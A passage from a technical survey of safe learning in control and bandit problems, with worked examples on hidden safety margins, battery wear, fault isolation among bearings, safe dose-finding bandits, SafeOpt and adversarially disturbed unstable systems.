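A controller that knows p is harmless can set p(t) = ws(t) and q(t) = 0. This keeps the imbalance at zero and costs λw²T. In the long run, a controller that never commits thus pays at least

g = w²(1/(1 + ρ)² − λ)

more per round, provided that this number is positive. The lower-bound theorem, which turns bounded evidence into a lost share of the oracle's advantage, then gives a long-run regret of at least ½g·e^(−2d₀/σ²) per round.

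### A worked example

Suppose no imbalance carries over (ρ = 0) and requests have size 1. The input cap is 1, the input weight λ is 0.25, the margin is 1, and the noise has standard deviation 2. Then precommitment information is at most 0.5 nats and g is 0.75, so long-run regret is at least 0.375·e^(−0.5), or about 0.23, per round.

The true loss is larger, partly because the oracle can lower its cost by meeting only part of each request. If it meets 80 per cent of each request, the cost is 0.04 for the imbalance plus 0.16 for the input, a total of 0.20 instead of the 0.25 for meeting every request in full. A run of 1,000 rounds gives the following costs when q draws on the margin.

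| Controller | Size of p | Size of q | Cost over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cautious: both inputs small | 0.032 | 0.032 | 878 |
| Safe oracle | 0.775 | 0.032 | 188 |

The cautious controller splits each margin evenly over the run and has a regret of about 690, the lowest possible for a safe run without commitment. By the sharper inequality from Gerchinovitz and colleagues, the learner can commit in at most 9 per cent of runs at a risk level of one in a million, so its regret is at least about 630. With the best test for Gaussian readings, the learner could commit in only about one run in 10,000, and its regret would be almost the full 690. As T grows, the regret approaches 0.8 per round.

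Good regulation also conflicts with learning in this system. The cautious controller always gives the two inputs the same value, so the average reading is the same in both models and the meter provides no evidence. The most informative choice, p = 1 and q = −1, yields the full 0.5 nats in one round, but the two inputs cancel, so the request is not met. It also uses up the whole margin, whichever input draws on it.

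### Reversing an input

Saligrama's other version allows only nonnegative inputs. A steady load w replaces the changing requests, only p acts on the state, and the margin falls by the input itself instead of its square. The evidence still depends on squares, so small inputs provide little evidence for the margin they use. One input of 1 and a hundred inputs of 0.01 both use a margin of 1, but the squares sum to 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Apart from a vanishing contribution from unsafe runs, the available evidence is at most the smaller of 2d₀²/σ² and Ud₀/σ², which is 0.25 nats with the figures above. Without commitment, the state stays near w/(1 − ρ) for most of the run, so, as before, the cost of not committing grows in proportion to T if λ is small enough.

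This version needs the restriction on signs. If inputs could be negative and the margin were linear, the controller could alternate between p = 0.5 and p = −0.5. Each negative input would restore the margin that the positive one had used, while every reading provided another 0.03 nats. After about 440 rounds the controller would have the 13.8 nats it needs. With a quadratic margin, each of these inputs uses 0.25 whatever its sign, so four exhaust the margin. The main version can therefore allow both signs without letting the controller collect unlimited evidence.

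### A very weak coupling

The one-sided version also shows that even a small danger can prevent learning. Suppose the margin falls by q(t) + γp(t) in each round, and the meter shows this amount plus noise. The true coupling γ is zero, so p does not draw on the margin, but the designer cannot rule out a small positive value.

In a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds, a coupling of 0.001 (1/√T) may or may not exist. With a load of 1, good regulation requires a p of roughly 1 in every round, which would use about a thousand times the available margin if the coupling exists. To stay safe in both cases, the controller must keep the total of p at or below 1,000, an average of 0.001 per round, so it hardly regulates.

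The average readings in the two cases differ by γp, which is at most 0.001, and under the safe limit on p the whole run provides at most 0.000125 nats of evidence against this coupling. At a risk level of 1/T², the exact form of the binary bound limits the learner to committing in fewer than one run in 100,000. Saligrama proves that for a coupling that shrinks like 1/√T, the share of the oracle's advantage that the learner loses approaches 100 per cent as T grows.

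A weaker coupling can do damage over a longer run, because the amount of margin used grows in proportion to T. To use p freely for a million rounds, the designer would need to know beforehand that the coupling was at most about one in a million. The designer could not safely learn this from the meter during the run.

### Why the square-root results do not apply

Treating the margin d as a second state variable turns the one-sided version into an ordinary constrained linear regulator. The pair (x, d) then follows a linear equation, the unknown coupling is an entry of the matrix B, and d ≥ 0 is a linear constraint. But several assumptions behind the √T results do not hold here.

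Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the learner observes the whole state, but here it knows x exactly and never sees d. They also assume that random disturbances reach every direction of the state, whereas no disturbance reaches the margin. Finally, they require a known safe controller that makes the effect of past actions die away, but the margin keeps the effect of every past input until the end of the run.

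Li and colleagues similarly assume that disturbances have a fixed chance of pushing the state some distance in any direction. They call this assumption crucial for their bound on the estimation error. In Saligrama's main version, the requests act as disturbances and keep the imbalance moving in every round. This movement doesn't help the learner because it doesn't depend on which input draws on the margin.

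In Schiffer and Janson's room, every change in temperature depends on the unknown a and b, and corrections made when a limit binds speed up learning. In the two-input regulator, by contrast, once the controller has used up the margin it must allow for in each model, it has to set both inputs to zero, and the meter then shows only noise.

All three results require a safe starting controller with some margin. This assumption does hold here, because setting both inputs to zero leaves the entire margin unused, but the controller can use that margin only once.

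A weaker comparator would not remove the linear regret either. The rule p(t) = 0.8s(t) is linear in the request and has a cost of 0.20 per round, so a learner that stays cautious also has linear regret against simple linear rules. Limiting the risk separately at each round, as Hutchinson and colleagues do, would not help either. The margin never recovers, so a run that breaks the limit once stays in violation to the end, and the risk in the final round is the risk for the whole run. Even if a risk of one per cent were allowed, the learner could commit in only about one run in ten.

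### How realistic is a hidden margin that never recovers?

Batteries that help stabilise the grid receive requests much like s(t). *Degradation-Aware Participation of Battery Storage in Frequency Regulation Markets* (Gokhale and Bhela, 2026) studies batteries that follow signals from the US grid operator PJM to raise or lower their output. A battery's charge resembles the linear margin with signed inputs, since charging restores what discharging removed, apart from conversion losses. Its remaining life resembles the quadratic margin, because every cycle ages it.

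The square is a reasonable rough guide to that ageing. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (2017) treats the loss of battery life as a fatigue process in which the damage from all cycles adds up, and reports that, for the same total energy, one type of lithium battery degrades ten times as much when cycled at nearly full depth as at 10 per cent depth. A quadratic law gives the same ratio, because each deep cycle does a hundred times the damage of a shallow one but the battery needs only a tenth as many.

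The comparison is weaker for sensing. According to *Degradation-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for State of Health Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), a battery's state of health can hardly be measured directly and has to be estimated from other data. But the damage leaves a lasting trace in those data. *Nested State and Degradation Estimation of a Satellite Battery with In-flight Data* (2025) uses the cell voltage to infer the growth of a film inside the cells, which permanently reduces their capacity. *Real-Time State-of-Health Estimation and Online Degradation Prognosis from Partial Battery Discharge* (Ispizua, Gil-López and colleagues, 2026) estimates state of health from incomplete discharges with an average error below 4 per cent.

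As with the heat-margin device, a sensor that reads such a lasting trace can remove the obstruction. In the worked example, one round with p = 1 and q = 0 would make the two possible margins differ by 1. About 110 readings of the margin, with the same noise, would then be enough to commit at a risk of one in a million. Waiting for those readings would add about 90 to the cost, whereas a learner with the original meter loses 690.

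With a test input of 0.5, the controller would need about 1,770 readings, more than the run contains. The calculation also assumes independent errors. If an estimate of battery health is 3 per cent too high every time, more readings will not correct it, and a smaller change in health might remain undetectable.

A battery owner who can put a price on wear can also accept some of it in exchange for information, which a hard safety limit would not allow. Gokhale and Bhela treat ageing as a cost to weigh against revenue. In their tests on PJM's signal and prices from 2023, bids that adapted to the state of charge lengthened battery life by 31 per cent and reduced revenue by 2.2 per cent, compared with always bidding full capacity. The linear lower bound applies when the controller must almost never exhaust the margin, the margin does not recover during the run, and no sensor can measure what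 remains. A part that accumulates fatigue between inspections could meet all three conditions.

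## Finding a fault among several components: closing part of the gap

With only two possible models, as in the power-converter example, the controller either rules one out or stays cautious. With more models, it can also rule out some and keep the rest. Saligrama describes an example where this gives the controller part of the oracle's advantage. In it, one of M components is faulty and drifts towards its limit, and the controller has a fixed number of inspections to find the faulty one.

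Suppose a machine has eight bearings, one of them damaged. At full output the damaged bearing warms by Δ degrees per round, while the others keep their normal temperature. The damaged bearing starts NΔ degrees below its limit, so the machine can safely run at full output for N rounds. The controller can't measure the temperatures. In each of the N rounds it picks one bearing and takes a vibration reading, which averages μ if that bearing is damaged and zero if it is sound, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Inspections carry no penalty and don't warm the bearings, but they end after round N.

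### Why the damaged bearing must stay on the list

At the deadline the controller lists L suspect bearings. It can remove a total of Δ degrees per round, so it cools each of them by Δ/L and runs the machine at 1/L of full output. At that output the damaged bearing warms by Δ/L per round. If that bearing is on the list, the cooling cancels the warming exactly. If it isn't, it is already at its limit and gets no cooling, so it overheats in the next round and the machine earns nothing more.

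Safety therefore depends only on whether the list contains the damaged bearing. A policy is uniformly safe if, whichever bearing is damaged, the probability of leaving it off the list is at most η. If the policy leaves off a bearing that turns out to be damaged, it has no safe way to continue.

The reward in each round is the machine's output, so a run with L suspects, including the right one, earns

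N + (T − N)/L.

With 36 inspections and T = 1,000, the robust controller keeps all eight bearings on the list and earns 156.5. The reward is 277 with four bearings on the list and 518 with two. The oracle, which lists only the damaged bearing, earns 1,000. Most of the gain comes from removing the last few undamaged bearings.

### How short the list can be

The inspections limit how short a reliable list can be. To calculate this limit, suppose the damaged bearing is equally likely to be any of the M. Entropy measures the uncertainty about its location:

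H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability that bearing j is damaged. With eight equally likely locations it is log 8, or 2.08 nats, and it falls to zero once the location is certain. The mutual information between the location and the inspection record is the average amount by which the record reduces this entropy.

Fano's inequality uses mutual information to limit how reliably anyone can pick the right one of M possibilities. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, also give a version for approximate answers, and a list is one kind of approximate answer. Let ε be the probability that the list misses the damaged bearing or has more than L entries. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) has a short proof of the list version, and Saligrama's follows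 the same steps:

1. Someone who holds the inspection record first asks whether the list is both correct and short enough. The uncertainty about this yes-or-no question is at most h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).
2. If the answer is yes, at most L locations remain, with an entropy of at most log L.
3. If the answer is no, the entropy is at most log M.

The average entropy that remains is therefore at most h(ε) + (1 − ε) log L + ε log M. Subtracting it from the initial log M gives

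mutual information ≥ (1 − ε) log(M/L) − h(ε).

Each reading depends on the location only through whether the inspected bearing is the damaged one. A yes-or-no answer is worth at most log 2 nats, and noise limits the reading to at most μ²/(2σ²). If c is the smaller of these two numbers, N inspections provide at most Nc nats, even when the controller chooses each one in the light of earlier readings. A policy that never lists more than L bearings and misses the damaged one with probability at most η (and η ≤ 1/2) must then have

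L ≥ M · exp(−(Nc + h(η))/(1 − η)).

With a weak sensor (μ = 0.25σ), 36 inspections provide at most 1.125 nats of information, so L must be at least 2.6 and no safe policy can guarantee a list of only one or two components.

The limit has no effect with the much better sensor in Saligrama's simulation, μ = 2.5σ. It allows up to 25 nats from the 36 inspections, and isolating one bearing in eight takes only about 2. The 25 nats is too high, because an inspection can provide the full log 2 only if the inspected bearing is as likely to be damaged as not. When all eight bearings are equally likely to be the damaged one, even a perfect reading of one bearing provides only 0.38 nats.

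The limit also hardly depends on the risk level. Under it, isolating the fault requires 2.00 nats at a risk of one per cent and 2.08 nats at one in a million. Going from 99 per cent certainty to near-certainty removes little entropy, although it can take many more readings.

### The elimination rule

Saligrama's rule keeps a running total for each bearing of the evidence that it is sound. A reading z from the bearing adds

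log(density of z if sound / density of z if damaged) = (μ² − 2μz)/(2σ²),

and readings from other bearings leave its total unchanged. The rule drops the bearing when the total reaches log(1/η), which is 13.8 nats at a risk of one in a million. In each round, the controller inspects whichever remaining suspect it has inspected least.

With μ = 2.5 and σ = 1, each reading z adds 3.125 − 2.5z to the total. Suppose the first five readings from one bearing are 0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. The total is 11.75 after four readings and 15.375 after five, so the rule drops the bearing after the fifth.

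The rule rarely drops the damaged bearing because the exponential of that bearing's total is a martingale, as it was for the worn device. This exponential is a likelihood ratio, and each reading multiplies it by (density if sound)/(density if damaged). Averaging this factor over the readings of a damaged bearing cancels the denominator and leaves the integral of the density for a sound bearing, which is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches a million is therefore at most one in a million.

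The controller can inspect the bearings in any order without weakening this guarantee, because the damaged bearing's ratio doesn't change while the controller inspects others. The threshold needs no correction for testing eight bearings at once, since only dropping the damaged one is unsafe. If the rule drops all eight, the controller goes back to the full list.

### The simulation

Saligrama simulated the rule with eight components, 36 inspections, T = 1,000 and a risk level of one in a million, averaging over 100,000 trials.

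| Controller | Reward per round | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust: keeps all eight | 0.1565 | 156.5 | 843.5 |
| List policy | 0.3893 | 389.3 | 610.7 |
| Safe oracle | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

The list policy closes 27.6 per cent of the gap between the robust controller and the oracle. Its lists contain 3.62 components on average. It isolates the fault in 10.6 per cent of trials, and in another 88.9 per cent it drops some but not all of the sound components.

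The mean list size understates the benefit because short lists earn disproportionately more reward. If every list had exactly 3.62 entries, the total reward would be about 302 instead of 389. The tenth of trials that isolate the fault supply 29 per cent of the reward after the deadline.

The lists stay fairly long because 36 inspections are barely enough for this rule. A reading from a sound component adds 3.125 nats on average, so reaching 13.8 nats takes at least 4.4 readings on average. Splitting the inspections evenly gives each component only 4.5.

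The policy never dropped the faulty component in the 100,000 trials. This is weak evidence of safety, because we would expect only 0.1 such failures even at the full permitted risk. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, and the actual risk is below the limit it sets. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the difference. For a likelihood ratio, the difference arises because the ratio usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and because the run may end before the ratio gets there. By a standard approximation, the jumps alone reduce the risk here to about a quarter of the limit. Lowering the threshold to about 12.4 nats would therefore still keep the risk near one in a million and save about half a reading per component.

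### Between "adapts" and "does not adapt"

Whether this policy counts as adapting depends on the definition. It uses the data to improve on the robust controller in 99.5 per cent of trials, but in 89.4 per cent it fails to find the fault and run as the oracle would. A yes-or-no answer under either definition omits the size of the differences in reward. The policy's reward is more than double the robust controller's but less than 40 per cent of the oracle's.

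The growth rate of regret would hide the same thing. With the number of inspections and the risk level fixed, both controllers have regret proportional to T. After the deadline the robust controller loses 0.875 per round and the list policy about 0.63, so the difference is in the slope. (If the risk level instead shrinks as 1/T², this improvement fades. At T = 1,000,000 the threshold is 27.6 nats, and 36 inspections would clear only about one sound component in a hundred.)

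Max-min would also favour the list policy here, unlike in the pump example, because the components are interchangeable and the policy earns more than the robust controller whichever one is faulty. But the max-min value of 389 doesn't measure the additional 611 that a controller with full knowledge could earn.

### How much a better search could recover

Saligrama does not claim that the rule is optimal, and most of the missing reward appears to be recoverable. The rule judges each component only by its own readings. But exactly one of the eight components is faulty, so evidence that one is faulty is also evidence that the other seven are working.

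A controller can use all the readings and keep the same guarantee. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the ratio of a candidate's initial probability to its current one, which is a martingale for the true candidate. By Ville's inequality, the controller can then drop a component once its probability has fallen to a millionth of the initial 1/8. That takes about 15.9 nats of evidence for the faulty component over the one to be dropped, and readings from both components contribute. Spreading 36 inspections evenly gives 4.5 readings from each component, which provide 28 nats on average. By this estimate, the inspections would leave about 1.4 components on the list on average, instead of 3.62.

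A better rule for choosing which component to inspect helps further. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (Cohen and Zhao, 2014) studies the same search for one abnormal process among M, but without a deadline. It shows that when readings are equally informative about sound and faulty components, as they are here, always inspecting the component that currently seems most likely to be faulty is asymptotically optimal as the permitted error shrinks. Ruling out the sound components one by one takes about M − 1 times as long, or about seven times as long with eight components.

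Combining this search with the probability rule should isolate the fault after roughly ten inspections on average. A controller with 36 inspections would then earn nearly as much as the oracle, so almost all of the gap of 611 comes from the learning rule and hardly any from uniform safety. With only four inspections, the safety requirement would matter far more, because even a controller that happened to inspect the faulty component every time would collect 12.5 nats on average, less than the 15.9 it needs.

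The faster search relies on exactly one component being faulty. The guarantee for Saligrama's rule would still hold with several faults, because the rule would keep each faulty component on the list with the same probability. *Sequential anomaly identification with sampling constraints for composite hypotheses* (Tsopelakos, Fellouris and Milenkovic, 2026) covers searches for several anomalous sources whose exact distributions are unknown. Its policies can sample until the error probabilities are low enough, whereas the bearing controller has to decide at the deadline.

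That deadline is strict only because inspections stop when it arrives. If they could continue, the controller could put all eight bearings on the list, run at one eighth of full output with every bearing safe, and shorten the list as more readings came in.

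## Repeated choices with an unknown safety limit

The inspections in the bearing example carry no risk, but in many other problems the only way to learn about an action is to take it. The simplest of these problems, called safe bandits, have no state that changes between rounds. In each round the learner picks an action, sees a noisy reward and a noisy measure of safety, and then faces the same choice again. A typical case is choosing a drug dose for successive patients when both the benefit and the side effects are uncertain.

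### Two actions that look alike

Suppose a machine has two buttons. One earns 1 per round and the other wrecks the machine, and a learner can't tell which is which until it presses one. If it has to press one, it can only guess. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

If the controller may also do nothing, for a reward of zero, it can stay safe but earns almost nothing. Each button wrecks the machine under one of the two models, so a uniformly safe policy can choose each button as its first press with probability at most η. Its regret against the safe oracle is therefore close to T. Precommitment information is zero because the first press is the commitment, and the controller learns nothing about which model is true before it.

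Plaut and colleagues note that some analyses miss this loss because they compare the learner with the best policy from the state it has already reached. Once the machine is wrecked, all actions are worth the same, so every action the learner takes is optimal by this measure.

The problem is solvable only with some further assumption. Plaut and colleagues list three kinds: every mistake is recoverable, the learner knows something about safety in advance, or the learner can ask for help. In their model, a mentor shows the right action on request, and the learner applies the answer to similar situations. The learner's regret against the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than T.

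### When the learner can abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, do without the mentor. An input x, a list of n numbers, arrives in each round. The learner either abstains, which earns zero and yields no information, or acts by following a policy that someone trained beforehand. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They make three main assumptions:

- Acting is beneficial at x = 0, which stands for the inputs the policy was trained on.
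- The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.
- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

The two-button problem can still arise under these assumptions. Suppose every input lies at distance T from zero. Acting might then earn 1 each time or lose about LT, and the learner can find out which only by acting. One bad attempt can lose about L times what an entire run of good ones earns, while a learner that never acts may forgo a reward of T. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

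When distant inputs are rarer, caution works. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the input is further than log T from zero. It divides the nearer region into small cubes and acts in each one until the data show that acting there is harmful. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × P(distance of the input is at least log T).

The first term is T^(2/3) for a single number and T^(11/12) for ten. The second term is the reward the learner may lose by abstaining on distant inputs. It grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution, because the probability of a distant input shrinks towards zero as T grows.

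This is weaker than uniform safety because the learner acts on some inputs where acting is harmful, and the analysis counts the harm as lost reward. In a run of a million rounds, log T is 13.8, so one mistake can reduce the reward by about 13.8L. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any single error.

### Expanding from a known safe action

In a safe linear bandit, the average reward and the average safety score are both linear in the action vector a. The average reward is θ·a, and the average safety score is φ·a, which must be at most α. Both θ and φ are unknown. Because of the linearity, the result of a low dose is also evidence about higher doses. The limit usually applies to the average safety score, but *Safety by Design* (2026) applies it to the actual score in each round, including its random part.

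Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, describe a simple algorithm that starts from a policy known to be safe by some margin ξ:

1. The learner estimates θ and φ by least squares and calculates how far off the estimates could be.
2. It plays the safe policy as long as the possible error in that policy's own safety score exceeds ξ/2. This happens in at most about (log T)/ξ² rounds.
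3. In all other rounds, it considers only policies that meet the limit even after the worst plausible error. Among these it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

If the true φ lies within the allowance for error, every policy that passes the test in step 3 is safe. With high probability, φ lies within the allowance in all rounds at once, so the safety guarantee covers the whole run.

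Suppose a learner chooses a dose x between 0 and 1 and receives a reward equal to x. The average side-effect score is sx and must not exceed 0.25. The learner knows only that s is at most 1, so it can safely start at a dose of 0.25. The true value of s is 0.5, so the best safe dose is 0.5.

Let V be the sum of the squared doses so far. If the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.1/√V. A learner that allows for five standard errors gives a dose of

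0.25/(estimated slope + 0.5/√V),

or 0.25 if that is larger. With the estimate set to its true value of 0.5 throughout, the doses develop as follows.

| Round | Dose | Total shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 207 |

The shortfall grows like 2√T. A learner that stayed at 0.25 would fall short by 2,500 over the same 10,000 rounds.

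In d dimensions, regret also depends on the safe action. Let Δ be how much less it earns than the best safe action, and Γ its distance from the limit. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, prove regret of order

(1 + Δ/Γ) × √(d³T),

up to logarithms, with no violations. The ratio Δ/Γ is the price of a safety margin. To gain a margin m at the limit, the learner can move a fraction m/Γ of the way from the best action to the safe one, which costs Δm/Γ in reward. (Scaled-back optimism in linear regulation uses the same move.) In the dose example, Δ is 0.25 and Γ is 0.125, so the factor is 3. According to Kitamura and colleagues, all existing algorithms of this kind have a factor of 1/ξ in front of √T, and nobody knows whether it is avoidable.

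A safe action with no margin is useless to these algorithms. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) gives the example of a drug that patients may take only with a proportional dose of a second drug, which controls its side effects. Giving neither drug is safe but lies exactly on the limit, so the learner has no room to experiment around it.

The comparator in these results is the best action that is safe under the true model. Because there is no state to control, someone who knew the model would repeat this action. The comparator is therefore the safe oracle itself, apart from the small risk allowance, whereas the linear regulators could only be measured against a weaker comparator.

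### The best point a safe search can reach

Without linearity, the learner may be unable to reach the best safe action. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, using an algorithm called SafeOpt. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. The learner searches for the maximum of an unknown function f and may test only points where f is at least h. It starts with a seed set of safe points and knows that f changes by at most L per unit of distance.

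If f is known to within ε at a safe point x′, the learner can certify another point x as safe whenever

f(x′) − ε − L × (distance from x′ to x) ≥ h.

Testing the newly certified points may certify others, and this repeats until the certified set stops growing. Sui and colleagues measure SafeOpt against the highest value of f in this final set, the reachable maximum.

Suppose a stimulator has 13 settings with the following benefits. The benefit must be at least 0, L is 1, and the search starts at setting 2.

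| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we ignore noise, the benefit of 1 at setting 2 certifies settings 1 to 3 as safe. The benefit of 2 at setting 3 then certifies everything up to setting 5, where the search ends. The highest benefit the learner can reach is 2, at setting 3, although setting 12 is safe and has a benefit of 5. The learner has no evidence that the benefit rises again beyond setting 6.

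SafeOpt keeps a confidence interval for f at every point. Among the certified points that might be the maximum or might help certify others, it tests the one with the widest interval. With high probability it never tests an unsafe point, and after a finite number of tests it identifies a point within ε of the reachable maximum. This guarantee covers the final recommendation but not the reward lost during the search. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* points out that expanding the safe region can itself cause high regret.

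A learner's regret in the stimulator example depends on the comparator. Once it has settled on setting 3, a learner loses nothing per round against the reachable maximum but 3 per round against the best safe setting, 12. If the learner can rely only on smoothness, no uniformly safe policy can avoid that loss of 3, and regret against the reachable maximum doesn't include it. However, comparing learners with the reachable maximum does distinguish good searches from bad ones. A learner that never leaves setting 2 loses 1 per round by that measure, while against setting 12 both learners have regret proportional to T.

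A backup policy can enlarge the reachable set. In *GoSafe* (2021), a robot can try a policy that could be unsafe, because the backup takes over before the robot breaks a limit. This lets the search cross gaps like the one at setting 6.

The guarantee also depends on the implementation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that practical versions of SafeOpt typically replace the proven confidence intervals with heuristics that invalidate the safety guarantee. It also criticises requiring a known bound on the complexity of f, and proposes an algorithm that needs only a known L and a noise bound.

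### A budget for total violation

Gangrade and colleagues allow violations but add them up. A round with less reward than the best safe action adds the shortfall to regret, and a round above the limit adds the excess to total violation. Cautious rounds cannot offset dangerous ones, so alternating between doses of 0.1 and 0.9 in the earlier example would raise total violation by 0.2 every second round, even though the average score would be exactly 0.25.

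The DOSS algorithm considers every action that would be safe under at least one plausible set of limits and picks the most promising one. It therefore needs no safe action to start from. In the dose example, it would give a dose of 0.25/(estimated slope − 0.5/√V), up to the maximum of 1. If the estimated slope again equals the true slope, the results after 10,000 rounds are as follows.

| Rule | Total shortfall | Total violation |
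|---|---|---|
| Always give 0.25 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Safe under every plausible slope | 207 | 0 |
| Safe under at least one plausible slope | 0 | 94 |

Without a budget, the learner must give up reward to keep a margin below the limit. A budget lets it test doses at or just beyond the limit without giving up reward. The third rule exceeds the limit in all 10,000 rounds, so it would certainly fail under chance safety, even though the excess is only 2 per cent of the limit by the end.

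Gangrade and colleagues prove that when the safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the limits at the best action satisfy a mild condition, DOSS has regret of order log² T and total violation of order √T. DOSS soon identifies which limits determine the best action, though it never locates them exactly.

No algorithm can keep both totals logarithmic on every problem. Suppose the slope is either 0.499 or 0.501. In 10,000 rounds at doses near 0.5, the learner collects only about half a nat of evidence, which is too little to tell the two slopes apart reliably. Any dose below 0.5 falls short by at least 0.001 if the slope is 0.499, and any dose above 0.5 exceeds the limit by at least 0.0005 if it is 0.501. The learner must therefore build up a few units of shortfall or violation in at least one case. In a run 100 times as long, the same argument applies to slopes ten times closer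 together and gives totals ten times larger. Das, Azize and Basu find a similar difficulty in *Safely Optimal* when the goal is only to identify the best safe policy, because doing so exactly is statistically unstable.

This obstacle disappears if small violations are harmless. If only violations larger than ε count, DOSS keeps their total to order (log² T)/ε without needing ε as an input. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the dose example, the total stops growing at about 44 after about 2,300 rounds.

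A budget can solve even the two-button problem if the wrong button does limited damage and the machine keeps running, because one press then identifies both buttons. The budget doesn't help if the wrong button ends the run.

DOSS becomes impractical as the number of unknown limits grows, because it has to search a set of possibly safe actions that has a complicated shape. Gangrade and Saligrama replaced this search with random sampling. Their method adds random noise, about as large as the estimation errors, to the estimates of θ and φ, then solves the problem as if the altered values were true. It adds a random vector to the reward estimate and subtracts the same vector from every estimated limit. Each draw has a fixed chance of making the best safe action appear both allowed and at least as rewarding as it really is. One version makes about log T draws per round and uses the most promising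 one. Without a known safe action, it keeps both regret and total violation to order √(d³T), up to logarithmic factors.

### Comparing lost reward with information gained

A safe search can stall, as it does at setting 5 of the stimulator, or continue towards the best action, as in the dose example. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, introduced a measure that distinguishes the two cases. In their model, the rewards may change from round to round. After each round, the learner sees the reward every action would have earned, but it receives only noisy information about the safety limit.

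In each round, their algorithm asks a standard learning method to recommend an action from those that may be safe, then replaces it with one that is certainly safe. The measure is

(reward lost by the replacement) − κ × (disagreement about the action played),

where the disagreement is the largest difference between the safety scores that two plausible models predict for that action. It represents what the learner could find out by playing it. The number κ sets how much lost reward a unit of disagreement can justify.

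Suppose the slopes still plausible in the dose example run from 0.48 to 0.52. The highest dose that may be safe is 0.521, and the highest that is certainly safe is 0.481, so the loss from caution is 0.040. At a dose of 0.481, the predicted scores differ by 0.04 × 0.481, or 0.019. The loss is about 2.1 times this disagreement, so with κ = 2.1 the measure is approximately zero. The loss and the disagreement shrink together as the plausible range narrows.

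Sridharan and Yoo's upper bound on regret has three main parts: the sum of the measure over all rounds, κ times the total disagreement the learner can encounter before it has learned the limit, and the regret of the standard learning method. For linear limits and rewards, the bound is of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms, where b is the radius of the region known to be safe at the start. The best earlier bound they knew of for this setting was of order T^(2/3).

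Suppose the only dose known to be safe is zero. Every possible slope predicts a score of zero at that dose, so the learner finds out nothing by testing it. The measure then equals the full loss in every round, for any κ. The stimulator search ends the same way. Once the learner knows the exact benefits at settings 1 to 5, further tests there add no information, and it still loses 3 per round.

The lower bound applies when, for some κ, the long-run average of the measure stays above zero however the algorithm chooses its replacements. Sridharan and Yoo prove that every safe algorithm then has regret proportional to T. They show that there must be a set of safe actions that the learner cannot expand, even if it knows the safety scores inside the set exactly, and that every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least a fixed amount.

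The two bounds do not match exactly. The lower bound is asymptotic and covers a simpler problem with fixed rewards, in which no unsafe action earns more than the best safe one. The upper bound shows that a suitable algorithm exists in general, but Sridharan and Yoo give a practical one only for special cases such as linear limits.

They also consider a learner that adds up the safety score minus the limit over all rounds and only has to keep this sum small. This learner can play the recommended actions without replacing them, and the regret bound then no longer depends on the measure. Bounding this sum is a weaker guarantee than bounding the total violation, as Gangrade and colleagues do, because cautious rounds can offset dangerous ones.

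## An unstable system with adversarial disturbances: regret against worst-case peak

In an unstable system, unlike in the bandit problems, a bad choice in one round makes the next round worse. For example, when a steel shaft is suspended between electromagnets, each magnet pulls harder as the shaft gets closer to it, so without correction a small displacement grows until the shaft hits the housing.

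Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a very simple system of this kind. The state is a single number that starts at zero and follows

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The controller measures the state exactly, and the effect of its actions is known. The growth factor a is an unknown constant in the known range from −Δ to Δ. An adversary chooses a and the disturbances w(t), each of size at most 1. The controller's score is its worst-case peak, the largest size the state can reach under any of the adversary's choices. Ho proves that the lowest achievable worst-case peak is exactly 1 + Δ.

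When Δ is 1 or more, the controller has to learn just to keep the state bounded. A fixed rule u(t) = −kx(t) leaves a growth factor of a − k, and no single k keeps |a − k| below 1 for every possible a. Learning works only because a stays constant. If the adversary could change a in every round, no controller could guarantee any finite peak for Δ ≥ 1.

### Why no controller can do better than 1 + Δ

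The adversary needs only two rounds:

1. **It moves the state away from zero.** The controller chooses u(0) before it has any data. The adversary picks w(0) = 1 or −1, with the same sign as u(0), so x(1) has a size of |u(0)| + 1, which is at least 1. Because x(0) was zero, a had no effect on x(1), and every value of a is still possible.
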